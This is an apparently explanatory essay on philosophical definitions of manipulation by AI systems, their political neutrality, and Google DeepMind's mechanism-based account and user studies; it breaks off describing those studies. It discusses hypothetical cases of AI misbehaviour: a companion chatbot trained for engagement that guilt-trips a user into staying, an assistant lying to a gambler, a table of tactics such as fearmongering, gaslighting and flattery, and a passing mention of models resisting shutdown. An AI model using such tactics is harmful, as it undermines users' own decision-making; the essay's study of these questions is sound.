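# AI manipulation as a harm: philosophers' definitions and the question of political neutrality

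## What manipulation is and what it would mean for the harm to be non-political

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that is neither open argument nor force. Giving a friend reasons to take a job is persuasion, but most people would call it manipulative to sulk until the friend takes it. Until recently, philosophers seldom studied manipulation for its own sake. It came up in discussions of other questions, such as whether a patient's consent to an operation is valid. Advertising, social media and now conversational AI have made it a subject in its own right, because software can talk to hundreds of millions of people and change some of their minds.

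Companies and governments have begun to list manipulation among the risks of AI. In September 2025, Google added "harmful manipulation" to the dangers it tracks in its most advanced models. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) gives the company's definition, which covers models with powerful manipulative capabilities that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out the capabilities that would call for extra safeguards, lists harmful manipulation alongside weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, though Google DeepMind (2026), the company's AI laboratory, calls the threshold for manipulation "exploratory". Chinese authorities list "cognitive risks" among the safety risks of AI. Both lists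 raise the idea of cognitive harm, which is damage to a person's ability to form beliefs and make decisions, as distinct from damage to body, money or reputation.

A public health campaign may also try to change beliefs systematically and substantially when the stakes are high. Google's definition therefore depends almost entirely on the word "manipulative" to exclude such campaigns, and researchers do not agree on what that word means.

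More than 100 experts helped to produce the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence. Its advisory panel had nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The report defines manipulation as influencing someone in order to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". It defines rational persuasion as influence by honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe. It calls the distinction contentious in practice: "researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence".

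Most of the reasons appear in the discussion of remedies. Developers could train a model to give only true outputs, but somebody must first define truth, and the training can backfire by rewarding subtler deception. Developers could instead train the model to promote users' autonomy, but it would then have to balance what people want in the moment, such as another hour of chat, against what they say they want after reflection. Monitoring a model's outputs for manipulation requires a definition of manipulation. Measures that limit the harm would probably also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications, presumably because teachers, counsellors and salespeople use some of the same techniques.

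One experiment in their survey shows how similar the two kinds of influence can be. Researchers had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories with 2,190 participants, whose belief in the theories fell by 16.5 percentage points and was still lower two months later. Bengio and colleagues list the result in a table of models' "manipulation capabilities" and, in the same row, call it arguably beneficial persuasion.

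### Between persuasion and coercion

Rational persuasion and coercion are easier to define than manipulation. In *Influence*, a chapter of a report on the ethics of AI assistants, El-Sayed, Brown and colleagues (2024) describe rational persuasion as an appeal to a person's rational faculties, chiefly by giving reasons. If an assistant tells a user that exercise is good for the heart, the user can weigh that, check it or ignore it. Coercion instead changes a person's options. A robber with a knife leaves the victim no acceptable alternative to handing over the wallet, and the victim knows what is happening.

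Deception aims to create a false belief. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, imagine someone who wants a partner to clean the house and lies that a mother is coming to visit. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. It doesn't always leave the victim worse off, since a traveller dying of thirst who pays a fortune for water still benefits from the deal. Another example is an online casino whose software detects signs of addiction and offers a free bet just as the gambler moves the cursor to leave. A nudge is a deliberate change in how a choice is laid out, meant to steer the chooser, as when a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level.

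These categories overlap. Susser and colleagues treat deception as a kind of manipulation, while other philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of deception. Nudges are even harder to classify. To Susser and colleagues, nutrition labels seem innocent because they help people reflect, while placing fruit at eye level is plausibly manipulative because it works outside the diner's awareness and exploits a bias. Defenders of nudging reply that something has to go at eye level, so the manager may as well choose well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle answers that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this does not entitle a job candidate to bump a rival out of the door just as it closes.

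Many kinds of influence fall between giving people reasons and removing their options. Noggle quotes a case from a 1986 book on medical consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes it clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is still not convinced that the drug is the best course and could refuse, but finds it awkward to do so and agrees. The doctor hasn't changed the patient's mind with an argument, and the pressure falls well short of coercion. Guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration, threats to withdraw a friendship, and making people doubt their own judgement also fall somewhere between the two.

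A workable definition of manipulation has to cover only some of the ways people influence each other without rational argument. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body influence people without telling them anything new, and so does a good suit at a job interview, and few would object to either. Anyone who counts every such influence as manipulation, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, must conclude that rational argument is the only decent way to affect another person. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Some say that the influence is hidden, others that the influencer does not care whether it reveals reasons to the target, and others that it leads the target into a mistake.

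### Autonomy and how a person comes to choose

Much of the worry about manipulation concerns autonomy, a person's capacity to decide and act for their own reasons. John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides the usual conditions for autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence covers the abilities needed to make decisions, such as rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity means that the desires and values behind a decision are the person's own, which many philosophers test by asking whether the person would endorse them on reflection. Manipulation can damage competence, as when an app rushes users into acting before they can think, or authenticity, as when it creates a craving they would disown. Bengio and colleagues add agency, the opportunity and freedom to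 carry out one's choices, and report that there is no consensus definition of autonomy for interactions between people and AI.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the content of a choice matters to autonomy. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, distinguishes procedural accounts, which concern how a person came to choose, from substantive accounts, which concern what the person chose. The standard test case is a housewife who chooses, with good information and after careful thought, to defer to her husband in everything. On a procedural account she is autonomous. Critics find that hard to accept because she now lives under someone else's authority, and they want to add conditions about the values an autonomous person must hold or the independence that person must keep.

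Christman points out that adding these values would limit the concept to ways of life "seen as acceptable from a particular political or theoretical point of view". Some philosophers think this limit is tolerable if all reasonable people could accept the extra values, but this leaves a dispute about who counts as reasonable.

A regulator who measured damage to autonomy by what people end up choosing would be judging whether their choices were good. The procedural reading avoids this by looking at how people reach their choices. On this reading, a voter loses some autonomy when someone tricks them into an opinion, even a sensible moderate one, but loses none when honest argument persuades them to support an extreme party.

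If a procedural test asks whether people endorse their desires on reflection, a thorough manipulator can shape the reflection too, and testing that reflection by further reflection starts a regress. Defenders respond by requiring that the reflection be free of distorting factors, but then somebody has to say which factors distort. When a patient with anorexia refuses food, for example, the refusal itself may lead doctors to doubt the patient's competence, so a judgement that is supposed to be about how the patient decides depends partly on what the patient decides. Some bioethicists have returned to substantive accounts because of such cases, and others have resisted.

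### Whether the word already condemns

Definitions also differ in whether they build blame into the word. "Murder" means wrongful homicide, so nobody can sensibly ask whether a given murder was wrong. A moralised definition of manipulation has a similar but weaker effect, because calling an act manipulative already counts morally against it. A non-moralised definition leaves that open. El-Sayed and colleagues choose non-moralised definitions for every form of influence they discuss and take up the ethics afterwards. The philosopher Allen Wood gives the main argument for this approach. He holds that moral debate goes better when words like "manipulation" and "coercion" refer to objective facts, and people then argue about whether those facts are grounds for condemnation.

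Someone who defines manipulation without calling it wrong can still hold a strong moral view of it. Many philosophers think manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, which other considerations can outweigh. Noggle's example is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Hardly anyone would condemn the interrogator, yet it seems plausible that a non-manipulative method would have been better had one been available. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, is much more permissive. He denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because so much of it merely smooths over awkwardness between people. German road engineers paint lines across the motorway closer and closer together before a dangerous stretch, which makes drivers feel they are speeding up, so they slow down. On a non-moralised definition, one could call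 this manipulation without objecting to it.

The choice of definition matters in practice in politics. Suppose a campaign advertisement frightens voters about crime. Under a moralised definition, people who think such a tactic justified will tend to deny that the advertisement is manipulative, and people who think it disgraceful will insist that it is, even when they agree on every detail of how it works. A non-moralised definition that refers only to how the advertisement works would not end the dispute, but it would make clear that they disagree about whether the tactic is justified rather than about what happened.

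### Coherence, harm and politics

Three questions about manipulation are easily confused: whether the concept is coherent, whether it names a harm, and whether it is free of politics. People who doubt that it is coherent usually point to how varied the cases are. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no feature people associate with manipulation, such as deceptiveness or pressure, is either necessary or sufficient for it, and Cohen likewise sees a cluster of resemblances without a sharp boundary. But this shows only that the concept is vague, and a vague concept can still be coherent. Courts convict robbers even though "coercion" is also vague, since nobody can say exactly where an incentive becomes irresistible.

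Even if the concept of manipulation is coherent, it may not name a distinct harm. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, so the wrong of manipulation has rather little to do with autonomy. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Susser and colleagues argue instead that the basic harm is to the process of deciding, even when the manipulator means well and the target ends up healthier or richer. This makes it a process harm, as opposed to an outcome harm, which follows from what people go on to believe or do.

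A coherent definition of manipulation doesn't settle whether the concept is political. Blasphemy is coherent enough for courts to have tried people for it, but that doesn't show whether it harms anyone or whether a state can punish it without taking sides.

"Political" has at least three senses here. A definition is political in its content if it names favoured or forbidden opinions. A clear example would be a rule that counted any message lowering trust in the government as cognitive harm.

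A definition that names no opinions can still be political in its application, because applying it requires contested judgements of fact or value. Take false urgency, a common sign of manipulation. A chatbot that urges a user to act on climate change or immigration before it is too late creates false urgency only if there is in fact plenty of time, and that is much of what the parties disagree about. Other judgements are about value. Noggle closes his entry with Sarah Skwire's complaint that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller detect manipulation wherever consumers make choices that the two economists find irrational, and so show contempt for people poorer than themselves. Noggle does not say whether the charge is fair to Akerlof and Shiller, but he takes the warning seriously, and it applies with more force to a government than to two economists.

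A definition may also be political because it rests on a political value. Susser and colleagues openly call autonomy "in many ways the guiding normative principle of liberal democratic societies". Christman distinguishes whether a conception of autonomy favours some ways of life over others from whether a theory takes sides simply by relying on autonomy, however neutral the conception. People who rank tradition or obedience above self-government have grounds to say that relying on autonomy does take sides. But this is a much weaker objection to a definition than that it lists forbidden opinions. Laws against fraud and assault also rest on values, and few people reject them as partisan for that reason.

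A rule can be neutral in one of these senses and not in another. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed to ban AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban would apply where this leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The text, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, names no opinion, so its content is neutral. Its foundation is the value of informed choice. Its application depends a good deal on who decides what an informed voter would have known, or which harms are significant. A censor's list of banned slogans, by contrast, is political in its content, but a clerk could apply it without making any contested judgements.

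## Three philosophical definitions: hidden influence, indifference to reasons and induced mistakes

A definition of manipulation that doesn't refer to particular opinions has to identify it by how the influence works. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in it. They call an influence covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Some vulnerabilities are biases that most people share, such as a readiness to follow the crowd, and others are specific to the person, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money.

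Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum explain in *Online Manipulation* (2019), a longer law journal article, that only the hiddenness is strictly necessary. Exploiting a vulnerability is how a hidden influence takes hold, and close targeting makes it more effective and more worrying. They also insist that somebody must intend the hiding. People know that habit and accident shape their choices without their noticing, but they don't expect other people to do this on purpose. If the target sees through the influence, it is only attempted manipulation.

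The argument that manipulation must be hidden starts from how people react when they discover it. They realise that they did not understand their own motives at the time, and they feel like puppets, whereas someone who gave in to a threat can explain exactly why. Susser and colleagues take this as a sign that manipulation damages people's authorship of their own decisions. Authorship requires that people can take outside influences into account, rather than that they be free of them, since nobody is. People can take an influence into account only if they know about it.

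They illustrate the point with a martini lover who should not drink. In one version, friends parade fine martinis in front of her until she has one. This is not manipulation, they argue, because she knew what her friends were doing and the decision was still hers. In the other version, she plans an evening of drinking, and friends who know she worries about her weight quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She stays sober and agrees that this is the better choice, but her friends have still manipulated her.

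One objection is that almost everything about a decision is hidden from the person making it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on assumptions that usually hold, and anyone who sees such a warning can guess roughly why it is there. If it turned out that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking instead, that assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden in the relevant sense. The same test explains why they accept nutrition labels but are suspicious of the cafeteria's placement of fruit.

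Software makes hidden influence easier. People leave records of what they fear, want and can't afford, and companies can search those records for weak points. Unlike a billboard, an app can then exploit a weak point at the right moment and adjust as the person responds. People also stop noticing technology that they use every day. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or like "a failure". Facebook denied using such detection to target advertisements. On the hidden-influence view, doing so would clearly have been manipulation.

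### Open guilt trips

The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), objects that some manipulation is done openly. In his main example, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. She cancels the trip. Mike hides nothing, yet this looks like a clear case of manipulation.

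Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum have given two answers to this objection that don't fit together well. In the shorter paper, they suspect that people who guilt-trip openly are usually trying to hide it and failing. That may be true of many people, but Mike isn't trying to hide anything, and one such father is enough for the objection. In the law article, they reply to Barnhill directly and deny that open guilt trips are manipulation. They say that Mike has coerced Janice if she can't resist, and that she has simply acted on bad reasons if she can. This answer is at least consistent, but Mike has taken away none of her options, so "coercion" is an odd word for what he does, and "acting on bad reasons" leaves out that he worked on her all weekend.

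Another of Klenk's cases is more awkward for the hidden-influence view. Zaire works in online marketing and knows how targeted advertising works. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She recognises that she is being targeted and tries to ignore the advertisements, but still begins to wonder whether she should have children. The hidden-influence view assumes that people who know about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. Zaire's case suggests that someone can know about an influence and still be unable to discount it.

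Klenk also denies that hidden influence is always manipulative. A nurse who assists at an operation affects a patient who never notices, and nobody would call that manipulative. This is a good objection to defining manipulation simply as hidden influence, but a weak one to the full definition, because the nurse isn't trying to hide anything.

His more theoretical argument is that if manipulation has to be hidden, the victim's awareness decides whether it happened. A salesperson who plays on a car buyer's pride would not be manipulating him if the buyer noticed. Klenk thinks that whether the salesperson manipulates should depend on the salesperson. The requirement might also encourage governments to tell people to be more alert when they should be restraining the manipulators.

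This problem looks less serious when manipulation is compared with deception. A lie deceives only if somebody believes it, but no one concludes from this that fraud victims are to blame for being gullible. Susser and colleagues, who make the same comparison, propose judging "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, whether or not a particular attempt succeeds. A regulator could act against such a practice without waiting to see who was manipulated. Janice and Zaire are harder cases for the hidden-influence view, because they are fully aware of the influence and give in anyway.

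### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own definition, a person acts manipulatively if they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals to the target any reasons for doing, thinking or feeling it. Roughly, the manipulator picks the method because it works, and would have picked it even if it had revealed no reasons. The definition requires no secrecy, lies or ill will.

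On the indifference view, manipulation doesn't require bad arguments. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) borrows the case of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they will win the election. On this view, she manipulates the voters. Shakespeare's Iago is a more familiar example, since he will use a truth, a lie or a show of friendship, whichever serves his purpose. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* compares the manipulator to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who, unlike the liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true.

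Klenk first called this "careless" influence, but he explains that the word misled people by suggesting laziness. Manipulators often plan with great care, but they don't care whether they are showing the target a reason, so he now speaks of indifference.

The definition is broad. Few sellers care whether an advertisement shows people a reason to buy, as long as they buy. Campaign managers choose photographs that move voters, and parents of small children often use whatever method gets them to put their shoes on. Klenk accepts that very many economic interactions count as manipulative on his definition, but he argues that this needn't be a problem, because "manipulative" in his sense is not yet a criticism. He also allows that coercion may be a kind of manipulation with force added.

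The reply is coherent, but it makes the word "manipulation" much less useful. If most advertising and a good deal of politics are manipulative, then a regulator who finds out that a chatbot manipulates its users learns little about whether to step in. The reply also fits poorly with an objection that Klenk (2024) raises against a rival view in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. He objects that if manipulation is whatever lies between persuasion and coercion, a job candidate's good suit could count as manipulation. But a candidate who wears a suit purely because suits get people hired seems to meet both of Klenk's own conditions.

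It is also uncertain whether the indifference view gives the right answer about Mike, although Klenk says it does. Mike thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty, and her parents' fear is arguably a reason for her to stay at home. If he harps on their fear to make her see that reason, he isn't indifferent. Whether he is indifferent depends on whether he would have said the same thing if it had revealed no reason, and Barnhill's story leaves that open.

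### Induced mistakes

Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the mistakes a manipulator tries to induce in the target's mind. His 1996 paper, which he quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that beliefs, desires and emotions are each subject to norms, and that manipulation is "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice at hand. In Susser and colleagues' summary of Noggle, a desire should be for something the person has reason to want.

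This definition explains well why some appeals to emotion are innocent. A parent who frightens a child about a busy road produces a fear that fits the danger, unlike one who frightens the child about harmless neighbours.

On Noggle's 1996 account, an influencer manipulates someone when he tries to put them into a state that he, the influencer, regards as faulty. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, a later discussion of this view, points out that it promises a parallel with lying, which would help to explain why manipulation is pro tanto wrong. A liar asserts what he believes to be false, and he has still lied if it turns out to be true. The same discussion credits Noggle with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy and rationality.

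A drawback of this definition is that sincere people cannot manipulate. Mike does not count as a manipulator, because he believes that his daughter's guilt is fitting. Neither does a preacher who terrifies children with a hell that he believes in. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard, on which the induced mental state must really be faulty. Mike and the preacher could be manipulators by that standard, but someone would first have to decide how guilty a daughter should feel or whether there is a hell. Barnhill thinks that ordinary speech is inconsistent on this point, which may be why neither standard seems quite right.

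The 1996 definition also fits trickery better than pressure. A teenager who nags her parents until they buy her a phone has not obviously caused a false belief or a misplaced emotion. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle widens the definition to influence that operates by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. He argues that this includes manipulative pressure because such pressure works through akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. The parents buy the phone even though they still think it is a bad idea.

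Some parents surely do this. Others may sensibly judge that buying a phone is better than another month of nagging, and it is hard to say what mistake they have made. Noggle himself writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it remains to be seen whether the claim about akrasia will convince people. Shlomo Cohen, who thinks manipulation has no strict definition, is unconvinced, and the two have debated the matter in the Journal of Practical Ethics.

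### Systems without intentions

Philosophers first developed each of these definitions to describe people, who have aims. Klenk notes that AI systems are generally thought to lack intentions, though recent models have revived the debate. If AI systems do lack intentions, then they cannot themselves manipulate anyone on the hidden-influence view, because it requires someone to intend to hide the influence. A company can still use the system to manipulate people.

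Noggle's 1996 definition leads to the same answer, because software that attempts nothing can't attempt to cause a mistake and has no standards of its own for judging a state of mind faulty. His 2025 wording more easily allows for manipulation by software, since it describes how an influence operates. Applying it to a machine seems to require an objective standard of what counts as a mistake.

Klenk thinks that definitions based on intention miss real cases. Some web tools show visitors different versions of a page and automatically keep whichever performs best. The winning page may make it exhausting to cancel a subscription, though the site's owner was only trying to increase sales. Klenk therefore replaces intention with function. He develops the idea in a Cardiff University blog post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), using YouTube's recommendations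 as an example. The system optimises for engagement, so its influence is not accidental, regardless of what anyone intended. On the indifference view, it functions manipulatively if showing people reasons plays no part in explaining what it recommends.

This makes the problem of breadth worse, because hardly any software has the function of revealing reasons. Klenk concedes that generative AI might count as necessarily manipulative, which he says "would not be at all helpful", since some of its uses are plausibly legitimate.

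A definition can also start from the victim. Klenk separates manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour, and proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello's beliefs would have the same flaw even if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. On this definition, technology could manipulate people without having any aims, although this depends on a view about what counts as an injustice.

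### A sad goodbye from a chatbot

An invented case shows how far the definitions diverge. A company runs a companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend, and trains it by rewarding replies that keep users talking. One night a user says she is going to bed, and the chatbot replies that it will be sad without her. She feels guilty and stays for another half hour.

The chatbot's remark is in plain sight, so on the hidden-influence view, whether it manipulates the user depends largely on what she knows. Susser and colleagues considered similar messages that Uber sent to drivers who were trying to log off, such as one telling them they were $10 away from making $330. They judged these not to be manipulative because they were neither hidden nor closely targeted, though they would worry about messages timed to a driver's upcoming bills. By that reasoning, a user who knows that the company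 trains the chatbot to keep her talking is not manipulated, even if she stays. A user who takes the remark for simple affection, however, is relying on a false assumption, like the smokers in the story about the alcohol lobby.

The hidden-influence view also requires that the company intended to hide something. If it rewarded long conversations and never knew about the sad goodbyes, nobody counts as a manipulator on this view. The company's claim of ignorance becomes hard to believe once staff have read the transcripts and left the training unchanged.

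On the indifference view, the sad goodbye is manipulative, whatever the user knows and whatever the staff intended. Training favoured the sentence because it keeps people talking, regardless of whether they have any reason to stay. But training favoured the chatbot's jokes and good advice on the same grounds, so on this view those are manipulative too. The complaint is therefore about the training goal rather than the goodbye in particular.

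Applying the mistake view requires identifying the user's mistake. She might believe that the chatbot will miss her. If nothing in the software can be sad, her belief is false and her guilt is misplaced. Or she might have no false belief but stay up against her better judgement, which would be akrasia. If she knows what she is talking to, enjoys the game and isn't tired, there is no mistake and so no manipulation. Philosophers dispute whether a machine could be sad, so on an objective standard it may be impossible to reach a verdict until they settle the question. On the influencer's standard, the company manipulates her if it thinks the guilt is misplaced and sets out to cause it.

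Each definition suggests a different way to fix the chatbot. Klenk compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, because each brings some things into view and leaves others in the dark. A designer who defines manipulation as hidden influence might add a notice saying that the company trains the chatbot to prolong conversations. That would do little for a user who already knows this and feels guilty anyway. A designer looking for induced mistakes would stop the chatbot from claiming to have feelings. On the indifference view, neither change would address the cause, and the company would have to change what it rewards the chatbot for.

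Klenk's example is a health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells him to be ashamed of the meal he has ordered. He doubts that a filter could reliably catch such messages by their wording. "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder, depending on why someone says it. Asking users to label manipulative messages also has a drawback, because their judgements sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions.

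Klenk suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to show the user reasons. A chatbot with that aim might have wished the user goodnight, or reminded her that she had wanted to finish a letter. He offers this only as an initial idea, and anyone who tried it would first have to decide what reasons the user had for staying or leaving.

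## Google DeepMind's account of process harm and its test on 10,101 people

Michael Klenk, who argues that manipulation need not be hidden, co-wrote the chapter on influence in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length report from Google DeepMind. The chapter partly agrees with him. It describes secrecy as common in manipulation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Mike could therefore be manipulating Janice even though he hides nothing.

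Because the chapter's definitions are non-moralised, Gabriel and colleagues need a separate account of when influence is permissible. Their account depends on context: the influencer's motives, how much the target can see of what is going on, who has power over whom, who gains, and what people expect from the relationship. People expect advertising from a shop, but they may not expect it from an AI that acts as their friend or therapist. An assistant might permissibly use some non-rational prompting to help a user stick to a fitness plan, while even honest argument is occasionally objectionable. Gabriel and colleagues cite the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, who thinks people have a right to discover for themselves who they will become through a life-changing choice, such as having a child. Even a well-reasoned push from someone else can intrude on that right.

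### A definition without intentions

A company that tests a model on thousands of strangers can't examine each relationship in this way. A companion paper offers something easier to test. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulative outputs rather than manipulative agents. Their definition has three parts:

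1. The system communicates the output in a way likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
2. The output does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It does so in ways likely to "subvert or degrade" the autonomy, quality or integrity of users' decision-making.

Rationally persuasive outputs share the first part, but work by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

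Daniel Susser co-wrote the paper, which quotes his earlier definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence. The new definition includes neither intention nor secrecy. It uses the words "likely to" in place of intention, which makes it much easier to apply to software. Researchers can test a message's likely effects by showing it to people, but they have no agreed way to establish what a language model intends. The definition is also narrower than Klenk's, because a companion chatbot's good advice needn't exploit a bias or make anyone's decisions worse, even if training favoured it for the same reason as the sad goodbye.

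Dropping the intention requirement has drawbacks, though. A chatbot that confidently gives an outdated drug dose seems to satisfy all three parts, since it misrepresents information and makes the user's decision worse, but most people would call that an error rather than manipulation. It is also unclear whose reactions determine what is likely. A guilt appeal that barely affects most users may overwhelm a lonely one, and El-Sayed and colleagues don't specify a probability threshold or a reference group.

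### Process, outcome and six mechanisms

The definition supports the distinction between process harm, which comes from how a system influences someone, and outcome harm, which comes from the results. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, an assistant might use good arguments to persuade a user to eat more healthily, and the user might then develop an eating disorder. In their table of harms, manipulation always involves process harm and may also involve outcome harm.

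El-Sayed and colleagues give five reasons for concentrating on process harm. First, a chatbot can adjust its approach as the user responds, and over a long conversation it can shift someone's views in steps too small to notice. Second, companies have neglected process harm, since their content rules mostly target outcomes such as self-harm. Third, the process is easier to work on than outcomes, which have many causes. Fourth, people agree more readily that manipulation is bad than about which outcomes are bad. Counting calories, for example, helps one user but endangers another who is underweight. Fifth, they expect that reducing process harm will also reduce harmful outcomes, because people whose decision-making a system has undermined are likely to make worse choices.

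The appeal to consensus slightly overstates the agreement, because Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad. The appeal is more plausible for specific tactics such as gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality). The double benefit is an empirical prediction.

The paper sorts the ways an AI system can persuade into six mechanisms and ranks those mechanisms by their risk of process harm, in order to find places to intervene.

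| Mechanism | Examples | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human or an expert | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, scapegoating | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Using a human name, simulating feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, agreeing with whatever the user thinks | Intermediate |
| Alteration of choice environment | Default options, framing, leaving out relevant facts | Intermediate |
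| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their views or personality | Lower |

The ranking reflects how likely each mechanism is to damage decision-making, though the paper describes it as "not an exact science". Personalisation comes last because honest arguments can also be tailored. An assistant can recommend the train to a hurried traveller because it is fast and to an environmentalist because it is clean. But the paper acknowledges that the same knowledge of the user makes fearmongering more effective against someone prone to anxiety. The mechanisms in the middle group also vary, since leaving out a fact that would have changed someone's mind can mislead them as much as a lie.

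### From a wrong to a harm

El-Sayed and colleagues take from Noggle the claim that manipulation is pro tanto wrong because it fails to respect people's autonomy. They infer that, in many accounts, some harm is inherent in the process. In their table, they drop this qualification and answer "yes" to whether manipulation causes process harm.

However, a wrong is different from a harm. Someone who secretly reads a flatmate's diary, finds nothing interesting and never mentions it has wronged the flatmate, but it is hard to say how the flatmate's life is any worse.

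Whether wronging someone also harms them depends on what counts as harm. Gabriel and colleagues follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who understood harm as a setback to someone's interests. If people have an interest in making their own decisions, a manipulator who takes over part of a decision sets back that interest, whatever happens next. The martini lover whose friends quietly post articles about calories has a healthier evening but less say in how it goes. Cases where manipulation benefits someone are therefore not much of an objection, since the claim is only that manipulation does some harm, not that it leaves people worse off overall.

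Failed manipulation is harder to fit into the paper's account. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that everyone she knows would be ashamed of how she plans to vote. She laughs and goes on weighing the candidates. She can reasonably resent the attempt, but her decision-making has not suffered. The message may still meet the paper's definition, because it was likely to degrade her decision. The definition therefore supports the claim that manipulative outputs tend to cause process harm, but not the plain "yes" in the table.

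Some successful manipulation is also hard to judge. For example, a phone assistant might lie to a gambler who has been trying for months to stop, telling him one night that the casino's website is down, so that he goes to bed. The lie harms him slightly if autonomy means control over each choice, but it may give him more autonomy if the word means running one's own life over time.

The influence chapter is more careful on this point. Gabriel and colleagues say that manipulation is objectionable at least because it fails to respect the user's autonomy, and may also be because it is harmful. That seems safer, since successful manipulation usually reduces people's control over their decisions, while a failed attempt can wrong them without doing so. Anyone who reports a count of manipulative messages as an amount of harm ignores this difference.

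### Significant harm in European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans manipulation only if it impairs people's decision-making and also causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to. Article 5(1)(a) largely keeps the conditions that the European Parliament proposed in 2023, though that draft said "likely" rather than "reasonably likely". All the conditions must hold, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Distorting people's behaviour can be either the objective or the effect of the "purposefully manipulative" technique.

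If impaired decision-making were already a significant harm, the last condition would add very little. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, mentions in particular harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests. Gabriel and colleagues report that some researchers had proposed that the Act also recognise "harm to one's autonomy" and "harm to one's time". The Bundesnetzagentur treats individual autonomy as an essential part of what the prohibitions protect. Even so, a chatbot that tricks someone into listening to a dull podcast would not breach Article 5, though it would cause process harm on Google DeepMind's account.

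The law and the 2024 definition are closer on intention. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. This fits oddly with the word "purposefully", though it suits the phrase about a technique's effect.

### Nine studies of one model

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published nine studies of its model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. King (2026) announced them in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, which defined harmful manipulation as exploiting people's vulnerabilities "to trick people into making harmful choices". This definition includes the outcome, so tricking someone into a good choice would not count. The researchers, however, measured process and outcome separately.

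Participants first recorded a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they might consider whether the American government should fund public broadcasters or whether India should have a single national minimum wage. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one of which worked better but carried more risk of side effects.

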